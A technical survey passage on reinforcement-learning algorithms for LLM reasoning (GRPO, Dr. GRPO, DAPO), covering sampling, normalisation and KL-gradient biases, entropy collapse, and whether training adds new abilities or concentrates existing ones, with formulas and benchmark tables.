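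Dynamic sampling discards groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong. Discarding the all-correct groups loses little accuracy, and they can instead be used to train the model to give shorter answers. Song and Zheng (2025), in *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, first trained a 7-billion-parameter model with clip-higher and dynamic sampling. In a second stage, they rewarded shorter answers, but only when every answer in the group was correct. Answers became 20–23% shorter on five benchmarks, and average accuracy rose from 55.3% to 56.1%.

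The hard problems matter more because the model has yet to learn them. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 32 attempts at each problem in DAPO's training set, and the model found a correct answer for fewer than half of them. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) makes the related criticism that a fixed group size steers DAPO toward problems of medium difficulty. Its method keeps the hard problems and gives them more attempts.

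Sampling more attempts takes a lot of compute when the success rate is low. At a success rate of 10%, getting at least one correct and one wrong answer takes about 10 attempts on average, and at 1% it takes about 100. The method in *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) therefore samples in stages and stops at the first success. When every attempt fails, the method replaces one with a correct answer from earlier in training, if there is one.

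Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hard Prompts*, argue that dynamic sampling also skews training on the hard problems it keeps. For a problem with a 10% success rate and groups of 16, a wrong answer's group is discarded if the other 15 answers are also wrong, which happens 21% of the time. Discarding these cases, which have zero advantage, makes the average penalty on the remaining wrong answers $1/(1-0.9^{15})=1.26$ times as large. A correct answer's group is almost never discarded, so its average advantage hardly changes. They conclude that the policy learns to avoid the wrong answers it has seen instead of building on the rare correct one.

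The calculation is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The discarded groups contributed nothing, and within each remaining group the positive and negative advantages still balance. The average penalty per wrong answer rises only because fewer wrong answers remain. Their remedy may work simply because it doubles the advantage of correct answers when fewer than half of the group is correct, which gives rare successes more weight. The remedy beat the best of GRPO, DAPO and a third method by about 5 points on average on seven maths benchmarks, with models of 4 and 8 billion parameters.

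None of these adjustments helps if the model never produces a correct answer. Qu and colleagues collected problems on which this happens and tried to make the policy explore more. Raising the upper clipping limit, as DAPO does with clip-higher, increased entropy sharply without making noticeably more of the problems solvable. Clip-higher can protect a rare success only after it has occurred. Adding easier problems sped up progress at first, but performance then levelled off below what the model achieved by training on the hard problems alone. Qu and colleagues attribute this to interference, in which updates keep improving performance on problems that already earn reward at the expense of the others.

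Showing the model part of a solution did help. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) reports that a solution prefix raised the average reward on hard problems from the MATH benchmark from 0.091 to as much as 0.790. A group with that success rate usually contains both right and wrong answers, so GRPO can compare them. But the policy is then learning to answer a different prompt. According to *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a hint that restores the gradient is useful only if the learning carries over to the original question without the hint.

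Qu and colleagues found that training with hints can help a model solve the same problems without them. They trained on a mixture of the original hard problems and versions that included a short piece of a human-written solution, with an instruction to build on it. The model then solved about 10% more of the hard training problems without hints, given 16 attempts at each. They attribute this to the model going back over its reasoning, which leads it from the hinted path to states it could also have reached without the hint.

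## How GRPO's averaging and scaling distort the gradient

DAPO changed GRPO's averaging after long answers degraded in training runs. In the same month, March 2025, Liu and colleagues reached a similar change by deriving the policy gradient for a group of answers and comparing it with GRPO's formula. GRPO divides by the length of each answer and by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but neither divisor appears in the derived gradient. Liu and colleagues removed both and named the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right". Other researchers found a third distortion, in the gradient of the KL penalty.

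Leave out the KL penalty for now, and assume that the policy has not changed since it produced the answers. An unbiased estimate of the gradient is then

$$\hat g=\frac1{G-1}\sum_{i=1}^{G}(r_i-\bar r)\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}|s_{i,t}),$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $s_{i,t}$ is the text before token $t$. GRPO divides the inner sum by $|y_i|$ and the advantage by the group's standard deviation.

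### Dividing by answer length

An update that multiplies $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)$ by some number for each answer raises the expected value of that number. In GRPO, the number is the advantage divided by the answer's length, so length becomes part of the effective reward. For the earlier group with one correct answer out of four, the effective rewards are as follows:

| Answer | Advantage | Effective reward at 100 tokens | At 1,000 tokens |
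|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.73 | 0.0173 | 0.0017 |
| Wrong | −0.58 | −0.0058 | −0.0006 |

Per token, GRPO rewards short correct answers more than long ones and penalizes long wrong answers less than short ones. When the policy cannot solve a problem, GRPO therefore favours longer wrong answers.

Liu and colleagues argued that this bias may explain part of the growth in the length of R1-Zero's answers, which many readers took as a sign of deeper reasoning. Teams that used PPO had also seen answers grow. PPO's formula does not divide the loss by answer length, but all five open-source implementations that Liu and colleagues inspected did. They suspect the division came from pretraining code, where every text fills a context of the same fixed length, so dividing by length only changes the scale of the loss.

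Dr. GRPO maximises

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb E\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1L\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\;\text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)\right],\qquad \hat A_i=r_i-\bar r,$$

where $L$ is a constant, such as the maximum answer length. Any constant will do, because it rescales the whole gradient and the learning rate can make up for it. DAPO's token-level loss also gives long and short answers in a batch the same weight per token, but it divides by the number of tokens sampled. If the answers in one batch are ten times as long as in another, each of their tokens gets a tenth of the weight. Under Dr. GRPO, a token's weight does not depend on length at all.

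In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH questions with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Answers grew longer under both algorithms while the reward was rising, but once it began to level off, only GRPO's answers kept growing. On five maths benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy was about the same. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model showed a similar difference in length.

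The paper's best-known result, 43.3% on AIME 2024, is weak evidence about the effect of the divisors. It comes from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained with Dr. GRPO for 27 hours on eight A100 GPUs. The model averaged 51.4% on the five benchmarks, against 48.0% for PRIME-Zero-7B, the best similarly trained rival of the same size. That lead comes entirely from AIME, where the model solved 13 of 30 problems and PRIME-Zero solved 5. PRIME-Zero was ahead by an average of 2.4 points on the other four benchmarks. The two models' training recipes also differed.

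In the same paper, pretraining made a much larger difference. Dr. GRPO raised the average score of a plain Llama-3.2-3B from 3.3% to 6.8%. After further pretraining on maths questions and answers, the same model reached 20.7%.

It is also unclear how much of R1-Zero's growth the length bias explains. Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero on the same 500 MATH questions and measured the average length of their answers in characters:

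| | V3-Base | R1-Zero | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0 times |
| Wrong answers | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9 times |

Wrong answers did not lengthen more than correct ones, which suggests that the bias was not the main cause. The comparison is imperfect because R1-Zero fails on different questions from the base model and the averages leave out answers cut off at the length limit. Still, correct answers became eight times as long even though the divisor favours short correct answers, so something else must have contributed.

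### Dividing by the standard deviation

If rewards are 0 or 1 and a prompt's success rate is $p$, the standard deviation of its rewards is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. GRPO therefore multiplies the prompt's advantages by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 at a success rate of 1/2 and 4.1 at 1/16 or 15/16. Liu and colleagues call this uneven weighting a difficulty bias. Normalising advantages is common in reinforcement learning, but usually over a whole batch, which scales every prompt by the same factor.

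The extra weight is only relative. Very easy and very hard prompts still produce smaller updates than prompts of medium difficulty, as Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show with an exact formula. Suppose $k$ of the $G$ answers are correct. Write $\bar s_+$ for the average of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)$ over the correct answers, $\bar s_-$ for the average over the wrong ones, and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. Without the division, each correct answer has an advantage of $(G-k)/G$ and each wrong one $-k/G$. Averaging over the group gives

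$$\frac{k(G-k)}{G^2}\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)=\sigma^2(\bar s_+-\bar s_-).$$

This is Dr. GRPO's update, apart from the constant $L$. GRPO divides it by $\sigma$, which leaves $\sigma(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)$. For groups of 16, the factors in front of the contrast are:

| Correct answers | GRPO ($\sigma$) | Dr. GRPO ($\sigma^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 or 12 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 1 or 15 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
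| 0 or 16 | 0 | 0 |

Going from an even split to a single success halves GRPO's factor and cuts Dr. GRPO's by about three quarters.

Bay and Yearick present three algorithms as different ways of handling $\sigma$: GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO does not, and DAPO discards the groups where it is zero. DAPO fits this description less well, because discarding those groups does not change GRPO's relative weighting of the rest. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) studies a broader family, in which the advantage is the reward minus a baseline, multiplied by any function $c(p)$ of the prompt's success rate $p$. Dr. GRPO corresponds to $c(p)=1$ and GRPO to $c(p)=1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

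Changing the weights changes what the algorithm maximises. Dr. GRPO follows the gradient of the average success rate. With large groups, GRPO follows $\nabla p/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for each prompt, and *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) identifies this as the gradient of a different function of $p$:

$$\frac{d}{dp}\,2\arcsin\sqrt p=\frac1{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

On this scale, raising a prompt's success rate from 1% to 11% counts as a gain of 0.48, while raising it from 45% to 55% counts as 0.20. For Dr. GRPO, both gains are 0.10. If one policy can solve every prompt, that policy is optimal under both objectives. The objectives still affect which prompts the policy learns first, and which prompts it favors when progress on some lowers accuracy on others. Someone who wants the highest average accuracy has reason to call GRPO's weighting a bias, but someone who cares more about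 rarely solved problems might choose it.

The shift in weights depends on the mix of problems. Bay and Yearick used Big-Math, about 216,000 maths problems, each with a success rate from 64 attempts by Llama-3.1-8B. With very large groups, the problems solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time would account for 24.7% of the total update under GRPO and 13.9% under Dr. GRPO. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 17.0% and 14.3%. The shift is small at common group sizes because small groups for such problems are often all correct or all wrong, which cancels most of the extra weight.

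There are also arguments that the scaling helps. After 150 steps in the same simulation, GRPO reached an average success rate of 99% on the hardest quarter of the prompts, while Dr. GRPO reached 88%. However, the simulated policy had a separate parameter for each of its 6,000 prompts, so learning one could not affect the others. Dividing by $\sigma$, which is at most 0.5, also at least doubles every update, so a higher learning rate could give Dr. GRPO some of the same speed.

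*Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) removes that second advantage by giving every weighting the same total budget. It proves that, in its model of how the success rate on a single prompt changes, GRPO's weighting reaches a target rate in the fewest updates. Progress is slow near 0% and 100%, where answers rarely differ in correctness, so extra weight saves the most updates there. But in some settings, two other weightings beat GRPO's in both theory and experiments.

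Ge, Yin and colleagues, in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, give a different justification for dividing by the standard deviation. They show that the variance of a prompt's rewards estimates the local curvature of the policy gradient, or how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. The division therefore gives each prompt its own step size, which is smaller where the curvature is high. They prove that this converges faster than REINFORCE without the division, assuming orthogonality (roughly, that the gradients do not interfere with one another). They also report a matching effect on synthetic tasks and GSM8K.

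A direct test on a language model found almost no difference between standard GRPO and Dr. GRPO, which drops both divisors. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K for 80 steps. Standard GRPO reached 52.6% in one run, and Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% in two. Dr. GRPO's average gain of about 1 point is smaller than the 1.5-point gap between its own two runs. Runs this short and small could easily miss an effect that builds up over thousands of steps, so larger ablations matter more.

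DeepSeek itself has since dropped one of the two divisors. The GRPO formula in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) subtracts the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation, but it still divides by each answer's length.

### The gradient of the KL penalty

GRPO's estimate of the KL divergence has the right average value, as shown earlier. Its gradient is wrong because the expected penalty depends on the policy's parameters in two ways: through the formula for the estimate $D$, and through the probabilities with which the policy samples tokens. The full gradient has a term for each:

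$$\nabla\,\mathbb E[D]=\mathbb E[\nabla D]+\mathbb E[D\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta].$$

When the estimate is part of the loss, the training software treats the sampled tokens as fixed and computes only the first term. With $u=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$, the estimate is $D=u-\log u-1$. Since $\nabla u=-u\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, the first term is

$$\mathbb E[\nabla D]=\mathbb E\big[(1-u)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta\big]=-\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)=\nabla\,\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

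The 1 drops out because $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) points out that the remaining term is the gradient of a KL divergence with the two policies in the wrong order. Adding the missing second term gives $D+1-u=-\log u$, so the intended multiplier of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ is $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

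The table compares the two multipliers for a single token. A positive multiplier lowers the token's probability, and a negative one raises it.

| Token's probability relative to the reference model | Intended penalty | GRPO's penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| 2 times | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Equal | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | −0.69 | −1 |
| 1/100 | −4.6 | −99 |

The two are nearly equal when the policy is close to the reference model. When the policy is far from it, GRPO's penalty barely resists a token that has become much more likely, because its multiplier never exceeds 1, but it reacts very strongly to a sampled token that has become much less likely. The weak resistance is a particular concern when the reward is learned.

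The two penalties also lead to different final policies. Under the intended penalty, the optimal policy is the exponential formula from the first section. For a single decision, Tang and Munos give the optimum under the reversed penalty as $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(\lambda-r(y))$, where the constant $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reference model is right half the time, a correct answer earns 1 and $\beta$ is 0.04, as in DeepSeekMath. The intended penalty then leaves wrong answers with a probability of about one in 70 billion, while the reversed penalty leaves them with 2%. In practice no run gets close to the first figure, so the difference in accuracy would be at most two percentage points in this example.

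GRPO's penalty has a further error when the policy makes several updates on the same answers. The tokens then come from an older policy, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, show that the penalty needs an importance ratio, which GRPO leaves out. *DeepSeek-V3.2* adopts this correction and multiplies the estimate by the ratio:

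$$D^{\text{corrected}}_{i,t}=\rho_{i,t}\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1\right).$$

This also corrects the gradient at the first update, when the ratio is exactly 1. The gradient of $\rho_{i,t}$ is $\rho_{i,t}\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, so differentiating the product supplies the missing term $D\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes another correction, which the verl library offers. The library returns the value of GRPO's estimate but takes the gradient from half the squared log ratio, $\tfrac12\big(\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})\big)^2$. The value of this second estimate is biased, but its gradient for each token is correct on fresh answers.

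Neither repair fully corrects the gradient for whole answers, because a penalty placed in the loss at each token does not account for how choosing that token changes the later tokens and their penalties. PPO and RLOO account for this effect by putting the penalty in the reward.

DeepSeek says that the correction removes systematic errors and helps training converge stably, but it introduced the correction alongside several other stabilising changes, so its separate effect is hard to judge. DeepSeek also reports that in maths a weak penalty, or none, can give better results. Zhang and colleagues' full method beat DAPO by up to 6 points on AIME, but it also changes the clipping and updates the reference model during training.

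Tang and Munos isolated the effect of the gradient more directly in two experiments. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH with $\beta=0.001$. GRPO's incorrect gradient and the correct one gave about the same reward at any given distance from the reference model, as the table above would suggest for a policy that stays close. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL divergence alone. The two models started far apart, and GRPO's gradient made little progress, while the correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence. Accounting for later tokens reduced it even faster.

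Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, found larger differences in ordinary training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on MATH with RLOO's baseline, and tried both the plain log ratio and GRPO's estimate, each in the reward and in the loss:

| Estimate | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plain log ratio | Correct gradient, stable | Gradient averages to zero, often unstable |
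| GRPO's estimate | Wrong gradient, collapsed | Wrong gradient, stable |

The plain log ratio in the loss restrains nothing, because its gradient is just $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ and only adds noise. GRPO's combination trained stably despite its wrong gradient, but it scored lower than the plain log ratio in the reward. At $\beta=0.05$, the relative gains from switching to the correct gradient were:

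| Model | Maths tests | Science tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% | 3.7% |

These gains are probably larger than a typical reasoning run would get. The coefficient is 50 times the one DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, and under either penalty, scores rose as the coefficient fell. Part of the gain could also come from one penalty constraining the policy less than the other, which may happen even when their coefficients are equal.

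Shah and colleagues also tested both stable combinations at $\beta=0.005$ on answers generated by a policy several updates old. Each kept training stable, while runs without a penalty became unstable. Putting the log ratio in the reward again gave the better final model.

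## Whether training adds abilities or concentrates existing ones

A model that scores higher after reinforcement learning may have learned to solve new problems, or it may more reliably solve problems it already solved occasionally. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, April 2025) argued that nearly all of the improvement was in reliability. Trained models beat their base models (the models before reinforcement learning) when each had one attempt per problem. With hundreds of attempts per problem, the base models caught up and often solved more problems.

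### Counting what a model can solve at all

The dispute turns on pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, this is $1-(1-p)^k$. Suppose training changes a model's success rates on two problems as follows:

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 1% | 25.5% | 96% |
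| After training | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% |

Accuracy on one attempt nearly doubles, yet the model can no longer solve problem B.

Sampling exactly $k$ answers gives a noisy estimate, so researchers draw a larger number $n$, count the $c$ correct ones and compute

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the share of $k$-answer selections that contain no correct answer. If one of four answers is correct, pass@2 is $1-3/6$, or 50%.

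Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B with versions that another team had trained with GRPO on maths problems. On the Minerva maths benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the public DAPO model started nearly 30 points ahead of its base model but fell behind when the number of attempts, $k$, was large. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, while its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

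One objection is that many attempts allow lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the correct answer 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They found the same pattern on programming problems, where a guess almost never passes all the tests.

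They then trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with each of six algorithms, on 2,000 problems from the Omni-MATH collection. The table shows results for four of the algorithms on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, a set of 500 MATH problems.

| Model | Omni-MATH pass@1 | pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| PPO | 26.8 | 69.2 | 75.2 | 97.2 |
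| RLOO | 28.1 | 69.2 | 75.0 | 97.4 |
| DAPO | 26.5 | 67.0 | 75.6 | 96.4 |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

These numbers support a weaker claim than the one in the paper's summary. At 256 attempts, most of the trained models match the base model, and on MATH500 they are slightly ahead. Only the longer GRPO run clearly lost coverage. At 128 prompts per step, that run went over its 2,000 training problems about 29 times. Between steps 150 and 450, its accuracy rose 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the Omni-MATH test problems. Some of the lost coverage may therefore be due to overfitting to a small set of problems.

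Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, gave a different result. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's answers scored higher than its base model at every $k$, so the base model's score at large $k$ was not the limit for a model of this size.

### Why updates favour common answers

A group without a correct answer produces no gradient, so training can reinforce only what the policy already samples. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that problems at the edge of a model's ability are the most likely to produce such groups.

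Training also favours common correct answers over rare ones. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derive the effect for a simplified policy with a separate parameter $z_y$ for each possible answer. With learning rate $\eta$, the average policy gradient step changes that parameter by

$$\Delta z_y=\eta\,\pi(y)\,A(y).$$

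Suppose a policy solves a problem by method X 30% of the time and by method Y 1% of the time, and otherwise fails. The average reward is 0.31, so both methods have an advantage of 0.69. The parameter for X rises by $0.207\eta$ and the parameter for Y by $0.0069\eta$, a thirtieth as much. As X comes to dominate, the probability of Y falls even though Y is always right. This doesn't reduce accuracy on this problem, but a language model uses the same parameters for every problem, so it may become less likely to solve another problem that requires Y.

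He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, looked for this effect in formal theorem proving, where the proof checker Lean rules out lucky guesses. They trained a 2024 DeepSeek prover with GRPO on 9,600 theorems. The trained model did much better than the base model with 1 to 16 attempts, but worse with the largest numbers of attempts, up to 512. They then ranked the correct proofs of each theorem by their probability before training and checked which ones had become more likely. GRPO usually raised the probability of common proofs and almost never raised that of the rarest.

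Improving pass@$k$ at large $k$ depends on making rare proofs more likely. Increasing a success rate of 1/2 by a fifth adds 10 points to pass@1 and nothing to pass@512. The same relative increase from 1/512 adds almost nothing to pass@1 but raises pass@512 from 63% to 70%.

He et al. suspect that the optimizer causes the bias, since GRPO's formula gives each correct proof in a group the same advantage. Another possible cause is that common proofs resemble one another, so an update on one also raises the probability of the others.

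### Entropy and performance

The loss of rare answers shows up as falling entropy, the measure that the developers of DAPO had used to detect failing runs. Cui and colleagues tracked it in 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. Two numbers per model were enough to fit the relation between validation accuracy $R$ and entropy $H$:

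$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b.$$

If accuracy were 30% at an entropy of 0.5 and 40% at an entropy of 0.2, the fit would give $a\approx23$ and $b\approx69$, and accuracy would stop at $b-a$, or about 45%, when the entropy ran out. From the first 36 steps of Qwen2.5 runs, Cui and colleagues predicted final accuracy with a typical error of 0.5 points in maths and 1.9 in programming. GRPO, RLOO and a third algorithm, PRIME, all followed the same curve. (Later researchers fitted performance ceilings to compute instead.)

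The curve describes runs without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty, and Cui and colleagues say it may not be universal. It also does not prove that low entropy causes the plateau. A policy becomes more certain as it learns which answers are right, so entropy would fall as accuracy rose in any case. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that other researchers improved performance by minimising entropy.

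Later measurements weaken the link further. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), the GTPO algorithm drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet its 7-billion-parameter model reached 71.0% on MATH500. When each model always chose the most probable token, DAPO had the highest score in that comparison, 77.2%, but its pass@64 was 92.6%, below the 94.8% and 94.0% of two other methods. Yue and colleagues made a trained model's sampling more random until its entropy matched the base model's. Its coverage improved slightly but remained below the base model's, so lower entropy explains only part of the loss.

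Petrenko and colleagues found that entropy over the whole run predicts accuracy better than entropy at the end does. Runs that lost entropy early ended with lower accuracy, while runs whose entropy differed only in the last steps performed about equally well. This fits the mechanism above, because a policy needs varied answers while it can still learn from them.

### What the remedies change

Some remedies adjust clipping. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that removing the upper clipping limit raised entropy in maths training and removing the lower one reduced it. This agrees with the reasoning behind DAPO's clip-higher. The paper suggests that clipping could be central to the loss of coverage, but it can't be the whole cause. According to Yue and colleagues, DeepSeekMath showed a similar pattern at large $k$, and clipping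 had no effect in that run.

Cui and colleagues restrain the tokens that reduce entropy most, which are tokens with both a high probability and a high advantage. Their method Clip-Cov removes the gradient from a small random selection of these tokens, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to the most extreme ones. verl lists the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B with each:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average over all benchmarks |
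|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.8 | 16.2 | 45.8 |
| + clip-higher | 35.6 | 22.3 | 47.2 |
| + Clip-Cov | 32.3 | 22.7 | 50.3 |
| + KL-Cov | 36.8 | 30.8 | 52.2 |

For a 7-billion-parameter model, the average gain over GRPO was only 2 points. Clip-Cov also does not guarantee stability. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* reports a Clip-Cov run whose MATH500 score fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000, as answers ran into the length limit, and never recovered.

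He and colleagues instead change the reward. Their unlikeliness reward multiplies the reward of a correct proof by a factor between about 0.75 for the most probable proof in the group and 1 for the least probable. They also take more passes over each batch. The first pass brings the common proofs to the clipping limit, so later passes act mainly on the rare ones. The table shows how many of the 9,600 theorems each version proved during a single pass through the data, with 32 attempts at each:

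| Training | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| None | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 7,860 |
| GRPO, two passes per batch | 8,008 |
| GRPO, unlikeliness reward | 8,023 |
| GRPO, both | 8,065 |

The modified versions also used a KL penalty five times as strong, but that change alone did not improve results at large $k$ much. The extra passes may not help in other settings, since *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that more updates per batch sped up entropy collapse and generally lowered test scores.

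Petrenko and colleagues try to hold entropy near a target throughout a run. Their method REPO does this by modifying the advantages, and ADAPO does it by adjusting the two clipping limits. Both methods did best when training on off-policy answers, where they closed the gap to on-policy training. The trained models could still learn a new environment afterwards.

Their best-known scores, 79% on the standard AppWorld test and 71% on the harder one, came from fixing rounding errors, without REPO or ADAPO. Rounding log probabilities to 16 bits makes the importance ratio slightly too large on average. For example, errors of +0.05 and −0.05 in the logarithm turn a ratio of 1 into 1.051 and 0.951, which average slightly more than 1. Good tokens then reach the upper clipping limit too early, and bad ones reach the lower limit too late, which reverses the effect of clip-higher. Computing the ratio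 in full precision removes this bias.

A group led from the University of Hong Kong changed how GRPO balances right and wrong answers, in work accepted for NeurIPS 2026 according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (*你的模型越训越「不敢想」*, 2026). *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that the advantages in a group sum to zero. In a simplified policy with one parameter per answer, this leaves the parameters of answers outside the group unchanged. Shrinking only the positive advantages makes the sum negative, which raises the parameter of every unsampled answer in proportion to that answer's current probability. This preserves more alternatives, but it boosts wrong answers as well as right ones.

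Dividing the positive advantages by 10 brought pass@256 back to the base model's level, but it could make training unstable. Multiplying them by 10 made entropy collapse. The group's method, A-GRAE, therefore shrinks positive advantages only while the average reward $\omega$ of the batch is low. It also shifts weight from easy problems to hard ones as $\omega$ rises, by multiplying GRPO's advantages by

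$$\frac{\omega}{2\sqrt p}+\frac{1-\omega}{2\sqrt{1-p}},$$

where $p$ is the group's success rate. At $\omega=0.2$, the factor is 0.66 for a problem with $p=1/4$ and 0.92 for one with $p=3/4$. At $\omega=0.8$, the two values trade places.

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the results were:

| Training | MATH pass@1 | pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.4 | 96.3 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
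| GRPO | 76.5 | 95.0 | 10.3 | 46.7 |
| GRPO + A-GRAE | 78.3 | 96.5 | 11.3 | 56.7 |
| DAPO | 75.0 | 94.3 | 12.0 | 53.3 |
| W-REINFORCE | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

The 10-point gain at 256 attempts on AIME 2025 is three problems out of 30. W-REINFORCE, an earlier method that also gives wrong answers more relative weight in training, did equally well there, so A-GRAE's advantage over it is mainly in single-attempt accuracy.

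### Longer training and harder tasks

The same table contains evidence against a fixed limit. Plain DAPO solved two more AIME 2025 problems than the base model at 256 attempts. He and colleagues also tested the version of the prover that DeepSeek itself had trained with GRPO. That training raised the success rate at 128 attempts on their held-out theorems from 83.1% to 87.5%.

The best-known case for new abilities is *ProRL* (2025), in which Nvidia researchers trained a small reasoning model for much longer than usual and on more varied tasks, with a KL penalty and regular resets of the reference model. They reported that it solved some problems on which the starting model failed however many attempts it had. The varied tasks are an important difference from Yue and colleagues' longest run, which repeated the same 2,000 problems. In 2026, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize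 Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* argued that a suitable sequence of training problems can also extend what a model can solve. Qu and colleagues' training with partial solutions, described earlier, also suggests that training can add abilities, since the model later solved more hard problems without the hints.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. If a base model gets each step of a 20-step task right 60% of the time, it completes the whole task about once in 27,000 attempts and has less than a 1% chance of succeeding even once in 256. If training raises each step to 95%, the model completes the task 36% of the time. One could say that training only concentrated existing abilities, because the base model could already do every step, but in practice the model can now do something it could not do before. The base model could hardly learn from the full task alone, because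 every attempt would fail in almost every group, so it would need shorter or easier tasks first.

Results on the short maths problems in most pass@k studies are therefore a poor guide to performance on long tasks. Yue and colleagues suggest that continued scaling and repeated interaction with an environment might overcome the limit they found.

### Gains from random rewards

Some models improve even when the reward carries no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO using random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, versus 29.1 with correct rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and the Qwen gains largely vanished on AIME 2025.

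The policy gradient alone can't explain the gain from random rewards, because their effects cancel on average, like the noise in Ahmadian and colleagues' test of RLOO. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to clipping, which favours likely tokens and so strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code, and its code-based answers tend to be more accurate than its others. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that the share of code-based answers rose from about 65% to over 90%.

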